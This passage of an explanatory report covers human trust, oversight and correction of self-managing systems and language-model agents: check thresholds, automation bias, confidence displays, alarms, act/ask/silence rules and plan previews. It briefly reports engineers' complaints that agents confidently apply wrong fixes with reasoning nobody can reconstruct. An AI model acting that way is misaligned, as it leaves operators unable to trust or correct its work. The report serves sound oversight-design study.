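which is still 11 points too high. (These numbers are invented.) An interface that shows her the upgrade and its consequences could save her those days of learning from mistakes.

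Distrust can also perpetuate itself. An operator can monitor software that gives advice even while ignoring it, but she can see what software that acts is capable of only when it is switched on. Once she takes over by hand, she gets no more evidence. Lee and See suggest this is one reason trust doesn't fully recover when reliability improves. A designer could keep the software calculating while the operator is in control, and display what it would have done.

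Trust depends on the pattern of a system's errors as well as their number. In two studies, a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large but constant one. People can learn to work around an error if they know when to expect it.

### Which actions are worth checking?

Suppose the manager takes 100 actions in a month and five of them are wrong. The operator spends 60 minutes repairing each wrong action. She can check an action before it takes effect, and each check lasts five minutes and catches every error. These figures are invented, but the method works with real ones.

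Let p be the chance that an action is wrong. Leaving it unchecked costs 60 × p minutes on average, and checking it costs five minutes. She should check if

60 × p > 5, or p > 5/60, which is about 8.3%.

If she knows only the manager's overall reliability, every action seems to her to have the same 5% chance of being wrong. That is below the threshold, so her best policy is to check nothing and spend 300 minutes on repairs. Checking everything would take 500 minutes. Checking ten actions at random doesn't help either, because it takes 50 minutes and catches, on average, half of one error.

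Now suppose the display marks 90 of the actions as routine and ten as unusual. If 1% of the routine actions and 41% of the unusual ones are wrong, there are still five errors in all (0.9 + 4.1).

| What she checks | Minutes spent checking | Expected minutes of repairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Everything | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Ten actions at random | 50 | 270 | 320 |
| The ten marked unusual | 50 | 54 | 104 |

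The operator saves 196 minutes because she can now tell the risky actions from the safe ones. The manager is no more reliable than before, and her opinion of it was already correct on average. In Lee and See's terms, her trust was calibrated but lacked resolution. A "95% reliable" notice would have been accurate, but she could not have used it to decide which actions to check.

The threshold depends on how long checks and repairs take. If a wrong action takes ten hours to repair, the threshold falls to 5/600, or about 0.8%, and even the routine actions are worth checking. The display should therefore mark deleting a backup at a much lower chance of error than removing four servers. The threshold also depends on how many errors a check catches. With the original repair time, if a check catches only half the errors, the threshold doubles to about 17%, and checking the ten unusual actions brings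 the total to 227 minutes instead of 104. Allowing for missed errors matters in self-managing systems because, as Bainbridge warned, people often can't verify decisions that were given to a machine for their speed or complexity.

The "unusual" marks also have to pick out actions that go wrong more often than the others. If they don't, a user who checks the marked actions loses 320 minutes, the same as when checking ten at random and slightly more than with no marks.

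### Complacency and automation bias

Psychologists distinguish two forms of over-reliance. Complacency is paying too little attention to a system because it seems to be working. Automation bias is following a system's advice without giving enough weight to other evidence. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues separated the two by the type of failure, looking at the first one after a long run of correct operation. If the automation gave wrong advice, following it was a sign of automation bias. If it gave no advice when it should have, failing to notice was a sign of complacency.

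In the web shop, the operator would show automation bias if she approved the removal of four servers although another screen showed that the database now accepts 1,000 connections. She would show complacency if the manager stopped making backups without raising an alarm and she didn't notice for a week. Researchers measure automation bias by counting how often people follow wrong advice when they have the means to see that it is wrong. They measure complacency by counting missed failures, ideally compared with the number missed by people who do the same job by hand.

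*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. According to Lee and See, people whose only task was to monitor the automation detected almost all its failures, while people with several tasks missed many. The results were the same when researchers repeated the work with experienced pilots and with rare faults, because they suspected that inexperience or unrealistically frequent faults explained the original findings.

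An operator can miss a failure without being careless, though. Lee and See report the psychologist Neville Moray's argument that the best way to monitor a system balances the effort of looking against the chance of a failure. Someone who does this perfectly will still miss some failures. In the worked example, an operator who knows only the overall error rate does best by checking nothing, and she then misses all five errors. A researcher who counted missed errors would judge her as complacent as anyone could be, even though the operator had made the best choice available to her. A fairer measure compares how often she looked with how often she should have looked, given what she knew.

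Personality questionnaires don't consistently predict who will work well with automation either. In one study that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, while the others detected 18.7%. But in the RoboLeader experiment, participants who described themselves as complacent did worse than the rest when the program gave its reasons. Changing what operators can see seems more promising than trying to select the right operators.

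### Showing confidence case by case

The marks in the worked example are a crude form of confidence display, which shows how sure a system is about each decision. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) reports the best-known test. Thirty instructor pilots, in two groups of 15, each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator while a neural network helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability, which Price gives as 70%. The other group also saw the aid's confidence, continually updated, and how it had changed recently.

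Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. According to Price, the pilots who knew only the overall figure made twice as many errors on the main task. They were also more likely to follow the aid when they shouldn't have, especially when their workload was high.

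The experiment was less informative about how much attention the display took up. The pilots also had to watch for an equipment failure, which occurred once in each session, and everyone in both groups missed it. McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the confidence display did not add to the burden. Price objected that when everyone fails, the comparison can't show that one display is less demanding than the other.

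In her own experiment, Price found no benefit from showing users the software's confidence. Participants chose prescription drug plans using software that recommended one, and they could agree, disagree or look at the details first. Some saw the software's confidence in one of several forms, including a human face with a matching expression, while a control group saw no confidence information. The type of display did not affect trust, and having a display improved neither trust nor performance. Price doubted that participants had used the information. She recommended testing such displays against a control group before building them, since an accurate measure of confidence is hard to program.

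These results don't necessarily conflict. An expert pilot whose aircraft is losing lift can see quickly whether a response is working, and has good reason to care. A shopper comparing drug plans already has many numbers to consider, and another may be too much. On-call engineers are more like the pilots, but neither experiment involved running computer systems. A simpler display may also be enough. Lee and See cite a detection experiment in which information from more reliable sources appeared at a different brightness, and participants gave those sources more weight. This is similar to marking actions "routine" and "unusual".

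Confidence is the system's own estimate of how likely it is to be right, whereas reliability is how often it is right. Price gives the example of a satellite navigation unit that bases its confidence on the number of satellites in view, the strength of their signals and the age of its maps. The web shop's manager does not account for the age of its information, so its confidence will stay high after the database upgrade. If the confidence figure comes from the same model as the decision, it will reflect the model's mistakes and make users more likely to believe them.

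A record of results is harder to distort. Lee and See recommend showing a system's past performance and how it varies with the situation. The shop's screen might read, "Removed servers under heavy traffic 12 times. Page time recovered 11 times. Since the database upgrade: tried once, did not recover." The operator can compare this record with a forecast of success. But the record helps only after the manager has acted a few times, so the operator still needs to see the assumptions behind a new kind of action.

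### When explanations raise trust in wrong advice

Explaining a system's errors can lead people to trust it more than they should. *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students judged whether slides of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier, while an automated aid also indicated whether one was present. The students initially assumed the aid was reliable, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even reliable aids. Learning why the aid might err restored their trust and made them rely on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

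A general explanation of why a system makes errors makes each error less alarming without helping the operator identify any of them. "The manager can make mistakes when its information about the database is out of date" may be true and reassuring, but the operator still doesn't know whether the information is out of date today. With a specific message, such as "Limit on file: 500, entered 14 months ago", she can check whether the limit is still correct.

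Explanations of individual decisions can increase people's trust in a system even when it is wrong. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) gave people two tasks that involved judging whether a review was positive and one that used questions from a law school admission test. An AI system that was about as accurate as the participants advised them. Its advice improved their results, in some cases beyond what either could achieve alone. Adding explanations brought no further improvement, but made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

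Bansal's team noticed that earlier studies found a benefit from explanations only where the AI was better than the people it advised. Persuasion alone can look like a benefit in such cases. Suppose people choose between two answers, so that rejecting wrong advice gives them the right one. Without explanations they accept 80% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice, and with explanations they accept 90% and 70%. The gap is 20 percentage points both times, so by this measure explanations haven't made them better at telling good advice from bad.

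| Share of advice that is right | Correct decisions without explanations | Correct decisions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 68% | 72% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 40% | 56% | 54% |

When a system usually gives good advice, any explanation that makes people agree with it more often will improve their decisions on average, but it will also lead them to accept more of the system's wrong advice. Overall accuracy can't show whether people are judging the advice better or just accepting more of it, so experiments on explanations should report separately how often people accept right advice and wrong advice.

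Experiments with language models have since had similar results. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a study that observed 16 people using a language model to answer questions, followed by a controlled experiment with 308. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers that came with sources or whose explanations contained inconsistencies they could spot. Sources let readers compare the answer with something outside the model, as a limit reported by the database itself would for the operator.

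In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) measured something close to calibration and resolution separately. They compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to each answer, and checked how well each separated right answers from wrong ones. People who read the model's ordinary explanations overestimated its accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence narrowed both the gap in confidence and the gap in separating right answers from wrong ones.

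This result is more hopeful than Bansal's, and it suggests that part of the problem is that these explanations sound uniformly confident. A designer could require a language-model agent to say "probably" only when its record supports it. But the method depends on the model's internal confidence being informative, and the participants were judging answers to questions. The same rewording may not work for an agent repairing a network, where the missing fact may be one the model has never seen.

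### Trust in self-managing systems

Researchers on self-managing systems have used the word "trust" in different senses. *Can self-managed systems be trusted?* (McCann, de Lemos and colleagues, 2006) starts with ordinary confidence or faith, but in much of its discussion another program does the trusting. *Towards Understanding Trust in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Van Landuyt, Halász and colleagues, 2024) reviewed papers from the field's main conference and found that the word still covered diverse ideas. Results about trust between components don't necessarily apply to an operator using an interface.

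One argument from McCann's group does carry over. If trust depends on being able to predict a system, trust trades off against adaptability, because a system that can handle unexpected situations may do things nobody expected. They suggest safety margins. In the web shop, the owner might let the manager choose between eight and 20 servers and require approval for anything else. The operator still couldn't predict the number, but she would know the limits of what the manager could do without her. Lee and See raise the possibility that a simpler, less capable system might sometimes do better overall because people can judge when to rely on it.

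de Lemos, McCann and colleagues, in *Academic Panel*, an earlier version of the discussion, also describe a way for software to put a number on trust. Their example is a building with several kinds of sensor that report where a person is. Each sensor advertises its precision, and trust is the probability that what it delivers matches what it advertises. A sensor that promises 10 centimetres and is 50 centimetres out is unreliable, while one that promises a metre and is 50 centimetres out is dependable. The sensor can't supply this number, because it could simply claim to be perfect. The software learns the number from recent feedback and from comparison with other sensors.

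When an autonomic manager forecasts a page time of, say, 150 to 195 ms, a separate program could record whether the result falls within that range. The interface could show how often the manager's past forecasts were right beside its next one. Users would then trust a manager whose wide ranges usually contained the result more than one whose narrow ranges often missed it.

In *How Can We Trust an Autonomic System to Make the Best Decision?*, Chan, Segal and colleagues at IBM (2005) complained that goal policies, utility functions and learning methods did nothing to reduce administrators' scepticism about automation. They proposed a system that would win its users' trust and continuously adjust its decisions to their preferences.

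Learning from people's preferences is sensible if those preferences concern what they value. A manager that learns how much the owner cares about spare capacity will make better decisions for her, and she won't have to write a utility function. But an administrator's corrections also express her beliefs about how the system works, which can be wrong. The operator who saw slow pages wanted more than fourteen servers. A manager that learned from her correction would add servers the next time, and the pages would get slower. She would trust the manager more because it did what she wanted, even though it had become less reliable.

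Appearance can produce the same result with less effort. Lee and See cite studies in which cool colours, balanced layouts and photographs made people trust websites more, and another in which pilots were more inclined to follow an aid blindly when it included detailed pictures. None of these features has any obvious connection with how well a system works. Lee and See's first recommendation to designers is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." A designer who tests a dashboard by asking operators how much they trust it can't tell whether she has made their trust appropriate or just greater.

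Engineers who now work with language-model agents have a further difficulty, because the agent itself keeps changing. CNCF's *What a room full of senior SREs confirmed about the trust gap* (2026) is an opinion piece from the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, based on discussions with site reliability engineers, who keep large services running. It contains no measurements, but it makes the specific complaints that agents confidently fix the wrong thing and that nobody can reconstruct their reasoning afterwards. It calls for a lasting record of every action, including the information the agent had, the policies in force, the model version, the explanations the agent considered and rejected, and the outcome.

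Such a record would let a designer calculate the error rate for each kind of action, which the marks in the worked example require. The model version matters because a 95% success rate under the old version may not apply to the new one. When the model changes, the display should start a fresh count and give early successes little weight. An agent that is wrong 40% of the time still has about a 22% chance of getting its first three actions right. At an error rate of exactly 8.3%, the threshold, an agent would have to take 35 actions before its chance of a perfect run fell below 5%.

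## When should a system interrupt people, and how can it avoid causing stress?

Marking a risky action helps only if the operator sees the mark in time. She can watch the screen for it, or the system can interrupt her. Both can be stressful, and people learn to ignore a system that interrupts them too often for no reason.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

Psychologists call this kind of watching vigilance. They long thought it was dull but undemanding, and assumed that people missed things because they were under-stimulated. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) reviewed the research and reached the conclusion they used as their title, *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*.

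The evidence for this claim includes an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers. In *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) had 64 students act as factory inspectors for 50 minutes. Every three seconds, an image of a part, drawn as three dots in a row, appeared for a fifth of a second. One part in 20 was damaged, shown by an outer dot half a centimetre too far from the middle. Half the students pressed a key for each damaged part. The others pressed it for each good part and did nothing for damaged ones, a routine that other researchers had designed to make people respond mindlessly. If vigilance fails because people stop trying, the second group should have found the work less of a strain.

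Both groups detected fewer damaged parts over time. They rated their workload almost identically, near the upper end of a scale from 0 to 100, and didn't differ in stress. Both groups reported more worry and distress, and felt less engaged, than students who had sorted playing cards.

The card-sorting lasted only four minutes because it was meant to check that the questionnaires could detect a difference. The comparison therefore can't separate the strain of watching from the strain of doing any equally dull task for 50 minutes. The inspectors also had a damaged part to find about once a minute, while an operator may wait days for a real fault.

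### Being interrupted

A system can instead let the operator do other work and interrupt her when something happens. Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) measured the effects of interruptions in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*. Their 48 participants, mostly German students, played a personnel manager answering a backlog of email. Each participant answered one set of 12 messages without interruptions and two sets while a "supervisor" asked questions by telephone or instant message roughly every two minutes. The questions were about personnel in one of these sets and about unrelated matters in the other, such as how many hot dogs to buy for a party.

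| | No interruptions | Related questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the email itself | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Stress (scale up to 20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Effort | 9.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

People worked about a tenth faster when someone kept interrupting them with questions, not counting the time they spent on the questions, and made no more errors. Mark and colleagues thought people sped up to make up for the time they expected to lose, and that this made them more stressed. An organisation that measured only speed and errors would have missed the stress. Whether the questions related to the task made no significant difference to stress, so an engineer working on a database may find a message about that database just as stressful as one about something else.

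*Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time, But Don't Affect Stress* (2010) reports an experiment with the opposite result. Short, separate emails are easy to hurry, but a long diagnosis probably isn't, because after an interruption the engineer has to remember where she was. Interruptions very likely change how people work, but whether they add time or stress seems to vary.

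### Losing control, and getting all the work at once

The results above come from questionnaires, which don't always agree with physical measures of stress. In a simulation of drone operation, *Metacognition, Hardiness, and Grit as Resilience Factors in Unmanned Aerial Systems* tested two sources of stress, a heavier mental load and negative feedback. Participants reported more distress under both, and the heavier load had the larger effect. The researchers' explanation is that overloaded people come to see a task as outside their control. Heart-rate variability, the variation in the time between heartbeats, usually falls when people have more to do, but it rose under both sources of stress. Someone who looked only at the heart data could have concluded that the task had become easier. The researchers suggested that participants were working to control their emotions.

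*Understanding and Dealing With Usability Side Effects of Intelligent Processing* (Jameson, 2009) describes how frustration can build up when people repeatedly have to put up with system behaviour that they dislike and can't change. This account is plausible, but it is an analysis of designs, and Jameson did not measure anyone's stress.

Earl Wiener called automation "clumsy" if it reduces work in quiet periods and adds it in busy ones. In the web shop, a clumsy manager would handle everything alone on a quiet Tuesday, then ask the operator for six decisions during the sale. *The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense* cites a long series of studies in which changes between light and heavy workloads made people worse at staying vigilant. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on the crews of armoured vehicles, adds that people are especially bad at watching for rare signals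 after broken sleep, and an on-call engineer may have to do this. This evidence is about performance rather than stress, so the case that clumsy automation is stressful rests mostly on the effect of heavy load in the drone simulation.

### Why most alarms are false

An alarm would spare the operator the watching if it sounded only when she was needed. Suppose software checks the shop every five minutes, and a fault is present in one of every 1,000 checks. The alarm detects 99% of faults and sounds in 1% of the checks when nothing is wrong. That seems accurate, but consider 100,000 checks, which take just under a year:

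- 100 checks coincide with a fault, and the alarm sounds for 99 of them.
- 99,900 checks find the shop healthy, and the alarm sounds for 999 of them.

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms (about 9%) are real. The operator gets roughly three false alarms a day and a real one every three or four days.

| | Faults | Faults detected | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 100 | 99 | 999 | 9% |
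| Alarm detects every fault | 100 | 100 | 999 | 9% |
| False-alarm rate cut to 0.1%, detection falls to 90% | 100 | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Faults ten times rarer | 10 | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |

Better detection barely helps, because the false alarms come from the huge number of healthy checks. Making the alarm less sensitive helps a lot, but the shop then misses ten faults a year instead of one. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, designers usually choose high sensitivity because they assume that a missed fault is worse than a false alarm, and they don't always realise that people may start to ignore the alarm. The paper also cites Sorkin and Woods's finding that a person with an alarm may outperform a person without one only if false alarms are fairly rare.

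The last row shows a problem for self-managing systems. If the manager learns to repair nine faults out of ten by itself, the shop is much better off. But unless someone adjusts the alarm, the share of alarms that deserve the operator's attention falls from 9% to 1%, which makes the alarm almost useless.

### What people do about false alarms

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding manual task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. Most students matched their response rate to how reliable they expected the alarms to be, so when a quarter of the alarms were true, they responded to about a quarter of them.

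This is a poor strategy if people can't tell which alarms are real. An operator who answered 9% of the shop's alarms at random would catch about nine of the 99 faults that set one off. If a check takes five minutes and repairing an unchecked error takes 60, as assumed earlier, checking saves time on average whenever the chance of a real problem exceeds 8.3%. She should therefore check every alarm if the chance is above that threshold, as it just is in the shop, and none if it is below.

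Unlike the students, who had nothing at stake and only two sessions of false alarms, a working engineer has had months of them and has other clues to which alarms matter. Quicker checks would help her even if the alarm became no more accurate. If the alarm message showed the reading that triggered it next to the normal range, and a check took one minute, checking would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a real problem was above 1.7%. People are likely to neglect repeated requests for approval in the same way, and language-model agents can produce many of them.

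### Act, ask or stay silent

A system can interrupt the user with a question, act without asking, or do nothing. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) gave a rule for choosing among these options, using the example of LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook email program. LookOut read each message that the user opened and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. Depending on that estimate, it filled in an appointment, asked whether she wanted one, or did nothing.

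To compare acting with doing nothing, let p be the probability that the user wants the action. The expected value of acting is

p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted),

where u is the value of each outcome to the user. The expected value of doing nothing has the same form. The two are equal at a threshold

p* = C ÷ (C + B),

where C is the harm done by an unwanted action and B is the benefit of a wanted one. The system should act above p* and hold back below it. Asking is usually less harmful than an unwanted action and less useful than a wanted one, so it tends to be best in the middle of the range. That replaces p* with two thresholds, one between silence and asking and one between asking and acting.

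Horvitz gave no figures for these values, so the ones here are invented. The web shop's manager suspects a fault, and p is now the chance that a repair is needed. Leaving a needed repair undone loses 60 minutes, and asking the operator takes five minutes of her time. The first repair moves traffic away from a server that seems faulty. If the server was fine, moving the traffic back takes ten minutes. The second repair wipes a disk that seems corrupted. If the disk was fine, replacing the data takes 600 minutes.

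The average loss is then 60 × p minutes if the system stays silent, 5 minutes if it asks, and 10 × (1 − p) minutes for the traffic or 600 × (1 − p) minutes for the disk if it acts.

| Chance that the repair is needed | Move the traffic | Wipe the disk |
|---|---|---|
| Below 8.3% | Stay silent | Stay silent |
| 8.3% to 50% | Ask | Ask |
| 50% to 99.2% | Act | Ask |
| Above 99.2% | Act | Act |

The thresholds also depend on what the operator is doing. During the sale, an interruption might take up 20 minutes of her time because she loses her place in something urgent. The manager should then never ask about the traffic, but move it if the chance that the repair is needed exceeds 14% and otherwise leave it alone. It should still ask about the disk, but only when the chance is between 33% and 97%. Horvitz argued more generally that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating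 on something else, so the system should require more certainty before it acts.

Good timing can make a system's questions less disruptive. LookOut waited longer before offering help with longer messages, because users preferred to spend more time on them before accepting help. It could also learn an individual user's preferred timing, and users could set the two thresholds themselves.

The rule is most dangerous where the thresholds are highest. Suppose the manager calculates a 99.5% chance that the disk is corrupted and wipes it, but the disk is actually corrupted in only 95% of such cases. Wiping then loses an average of 30 minutes, six times as much as asking. An error of a few percentage points hardly matters for the traffic, but an irreversible repair requires probability estimates more accurate than anyone is likely to have verified. A designer could reasonably make the manager ask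 before every such repair.

Mutlu's 2026 course slides on interaction design still present Horvitz's work as the foundational framework for systems that act without waiting for a command. Language-model agents can take many more kinds of action than LookOut, but they also need an estimate of p and some idea of how much an interruption would disrupt the user.

### Managing the people

LookOut had one user, who was sitting at the screen, but an autonomic manager may have to choose whom to contact and how. *&lt;username&gt;, I Need You! Initiative and Interaction in Autonomic Systems* (2005), by Kaminski, Agrawal and colleagues, addresses this problem. They agreed that systems should be transparent and accountable, but thought these qualities "necessary, but not sufficient" for trust. They wanted a system to behave like a good subordinate, who reports clearly, takes initiative within limits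 and asks for help when a problem is too difficult. They thought that asking for help in this way would ultimately decide whether people could trust the system, however skilled it was.

One proposal is for the system to keep a model of each person that covers their skills, role, contact methods and how quickly they tend to reply. The system would then run its usual control loop with the person as the managed element, reading their replies and sending them messages. It could use an on-screen indicator for continuous, low-priority information and an instant message for something urgent. Each message would offer a choice of actions, and the person could reply in the same medium or easily pass the message on to a colleague.

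For example, suppose the system faces a medium-priority problem that loosely resembles an earlier one, the repair is reversible, and everyone relevant has recently received a message. The system would make the repair and send a low-priority email. If the matter were urgent and the best repair irreversible, it would send an instant message to somebody available. This is close to Horvitz's rule without the numbers.

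The proposal's advice on channels is sensible, but it had not yet been tested on users. The proposal aimed to get people to adopt autonomic systems. Operators may come to trust a system because it reports politely to the right person, when they need to know whether its repairs work.

### Does silence mean yes?

Kaminski and colleagues suggested that the system treat silence after a notification as approval, and silence after a question as permission to use its own judgement, so that busy people would not have to answer every message. That aim is reasonable, but the approach works only if the person has read the message.

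There are good reasons to doubt that silence means consent. Bliss's students left alarms unanswered because earlier ones had been false, which isn't evidence that they approved of the current one. All 30 pilots in McGuirl and Sarter's experiment missed the equipment failure, so their lack of response wasn't consent. Kaminski and colleagues themselves wanted the system to account for people replying slowly at weekends or never replying at all.

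An operator's silence is stronger evidence that an action was right if she reads the messages more often. Suppose 5% of the manager's actions are wrong, and the operator objects to every wrong action she reads about.

| Messages she reads | Chance that an action is wrong, given her silence |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 4.5% |

An attentive operator's silence is good evidence that the manager acted correctly, but it is almost no evidence if she reads only a tenth of her messages, even if she notices every error she reads about. A system that counted such silence as approval would gradually build a record of successes that nobody had checked.

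LookOut, by contrast, treated silence as a sign that the user was busy or uninterested. If she didn't answer its question, it withdrew without acting. That default is safe for a calendar, but in a self-managing system, leaving a fault alone can be expensive.

When nobody answers, the manager must again choose between acting and doing nothing, with roughly the same probability p that the repair is needed. On the figures for a quiet day, it should move the traffic if p is above 14%, and wipe the disk only if p is above 91%. Before wiping the disk, it should try to reach somebody else. The message can include a button marked "seen", which takes a second to press and lets the manager distinguish an operator who has no objection from one who is asleep.

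### Side effects

Jameson compared the unwanted effects of intelligent software to the side effects of a medicine, which may have no obvious connection with its benefits. He described nine kinds and examined what causes each one and how it changes with use. He classed intrusiveness under poor timing. It arises when software acts or makes suggestions unprompted, and when it requests confirmation, a step designers add to give people control. A badly timed message is at least irritating. It may also lead the user to neglect either her task or the message, which can cause an accident in a moving car.

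Some side effects fade as people learn which messages deserve attention, but users may give up on a system before then. The designers of RADAR, an email assistant that Jameson discusses, therefore tried to keep it from falsely identifying tasks when users were new to it, since beginners would probably never notice the tasks it missed. A system that repairs a web shop can accept misses less freely, because a missed fault matters even on the first day. It can still start with few kinds of message and let the operator choose how she receives the less urgent ones.

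The user model that Kaminski's group proposed would threaten privacy, which is another of Jameson's side effects. A record of how fast each engineer replies at 3 a.m. would help the system choose whom to wake, but it would also interest the engineers' employer. Jameson suggests storing less data, deleting it sooner, and letting people inspect and correct what the system has inferred about them.

### Knowing when somebody can attend

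A system could in theory monitor the operator's attention and pick a good moment to interrupt. Much of this research is on air traffic control. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk*, a systematic review from 2026, found that more than half the studies recorded the brain's electrical activity. Most of the studies took place in simulators. None had used live operational data to test a model that predicts lapses in attention, so the review does not show that such a product would work on a real shift in a data centre.

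In *Designing for human attention* (2025), Sharpe and Tyndall argue that we should plan for attention to fail. They report that even elite soldiers with intensive training can't stay vigilant indefinitely, and that lifeguards in complex conditions begin to miss things within five minutes. They recommend regular breaks, and leaving continuous monitoring to machines so that people can concentrate on work that needs judgement. The paper is a commentary rather than a new experiment, but its advice is much easier to act on than a forecast of when someone's attention will lapse.

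An on-call team can plan for lapses by having the system send an urgent message to a second person if the first doesn't acknowledge it. If each has a 30% chance of missing it, and they miss messages independently, the chance that both miss it is 9%. The chance is higher if the same crisis is keeping both busy.

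## How can people preview, correct and undo what the system does?

An engineer who answers an urgent message still needs a way to correct the manager. She can change its goal, edit or reject its plan, or reverse something it has already done. Mistakes, including those in the goal, are easiest to fix before the manager acts.

### Goals that a system follows too exactly

The web shop's goal is to keep page time under 200 milliseconds at the lowest cost. The manager first finds the arrangements that meet the time limit, then picks the cheapest of them. The goal sets no limit on spending, so the manager will pick that arrangement however expensive it is.

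Suppose the owner lets the manager rent a bigger database as well as more servers, and each server costs $1 an hour, including its share of the database. Ten servers cost $240 a day. One night, another company's badly written program starts copying the whole catalogue, and traffic rises to 9,000 requests a second. The manager rents 90 servers, which cost $2,160 a day. Pages stay fast, but most of them go to the program. The owner would have preferred slow pages that night, but she never told the manager because she hadn't imagined having to choose between fast pages and a lower bill.

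She could add "and never spend more than $400 a day". That pays for sixteen servers, which can handle 1,600 requests a second. Above that rate, the manager can't keep pages fast and stay within the budget, so she also has to decide which matters more.

The page-time goal leaves another gap, because it puts no limit on 5% of pages. If checkout pages make up 4% of the pages served, every one of them could take 30 seconds and the shop would still meet its goal. To save money, a manager might move the checkout to the slowest, cheapest server. Even if the slow 5% are spread at random, a customer who opens 20 pages has a 64% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰).

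An interface could expose both problems by playing back its reading of the goal before the manager acts on it. Repeating the owner's words wouldn't help, because she wrote them and agrees with them. She needs to see what follows from them:

- "No spending limit. At ten times today's traffic: 90 servers, $2,160 a day."
- "5% of pages may take any length of time. Checkout is 4% of pages."

The software can produce the first line by running its planner on conditions far outside the normal range. To produce the second, it has to search for bad situations that still satisfy the goal. There are far too many of these to list, so a designer has to guess which ones the owner would mind, and some misreadings will go unnoticed.

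Goals also go out of date. Gerasimou, Vogel and Diaconescu (2019), in *Software Engineering for Intelligent and Autonomous Systems*, report that a seminar group named changing goals as one of three fundamental challenges for autonomous systems, because people redefine their goals or have to adjust them to unforeseen situations. A playback that the owner approved last year may no longer match what she wants for her shop.

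### Plans and dry runs

Even with the right goal, a system can choose harmful steps. Terraform, a widely used tool that sets up servers, networks and databases from written descriptions, shows engineers its steps in advance:

1. An engineer edits the description, for instance from fourteen servers to ten.
2. Terraform asks the cloud provider what exists now and compares the answer with the description.
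3. It lists what it would create, change, destroy, or destroy and replace.
4. The engineer reads this plan and approves or abandons it.
5. Terraform makes the changes, in an order that respects which parts depend on which.

If a cloud provider can't change a particular setting on an existing database, a one-word edit to that setting makes Terraform delete the database and create an empty one. The edit looks harmless in the file, but users can catch it by looking for "destroy and replace" in the plan before they apply it.

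In a dry run, Kubernetes checks a proposed change against its rules as if the change were real, and returns the result without saving it. This tells the engineer whether Kubernetes would accept the change. Because Kubernetes doesn't save the change, its controllers never respond to it, so a dry run of the change from fourteen servers to ten shows the new number but not the effect on page time. To learn how the shop would behave, she needs a forecast from a model, or a test system like the ones IBM's administrators rehearsed on.

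A preview can also be out of date by the time somebody approves it. Suppose traffic is 850 requests a second at 2:00 a.m., and the manager proposes nine servers, which can handle 900. By the time the operator approves the plan at 2:20, traffic has reached 950, so the pages slow down even though the plan runs exactly as the preview showed.

Existing tools protect against some of this. Terraform won't apply a saved plan if its record of the system has changed since it made the plan, but a change made directly with the cloud provider doesn't alter that record. In Kubernetes, the command for changing the number of copies can include the number the engineer expects to find, so a change from fourteen to nine fails if there are no longer fourteen. Neither check would have helped at 2:20, because only the traffic had changed. The manager would have to attach the condition "traffic below 900" to its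 plan and test it immediately before acting, so that the check isn't out of date, as Enactor A's was in the DynamoDB failure.

### A robot that rehearses in virtual reality

*Enhancing Human-in-the-Loop Adaptive Systems through Digital Twins and VR Interfaces* (Yigitbas, Karakaya and colleagues, 2021) describes a preview that people could walk around in. A camera locates coloured cubes on a table, and a headset shows a digital twin, a virtual copy of the cubes and the robot arm that moves them. The user puts the virtual cubes where she wants them, and a planner works out the moves. The virtual arm acts these out, and the real arm moves only after she approves. The researchers compared this method with one in which the user guides the virtual arm through every movement.

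Fourteen people used both methods to sort three cubes, so each method involved 42 cubes.

| | User sets the goal | User guides the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 112 seconds | 173 seconds |
| Cubes in the right place in virtual reality | 39 | 39 |
| Cubes in the right place on the real table | 34 | 31 |
| Usability score (out of 100) | 80.5 | 63.8 |

One participant never sent the instructions to the robot, which accounts for the three cubes missing from the second row. The other participants got perfect results in virtual reality, but when they set the goal and let the planner choose the moves, the real arm misplaced five of their 39 cubes. Yigitbas and colleagues attribute the difference to imprecise sensor data. If the camera gets a cube's position slightly wrong, the planner and the preview both use the wrong position, so the preview doesn't show the error.

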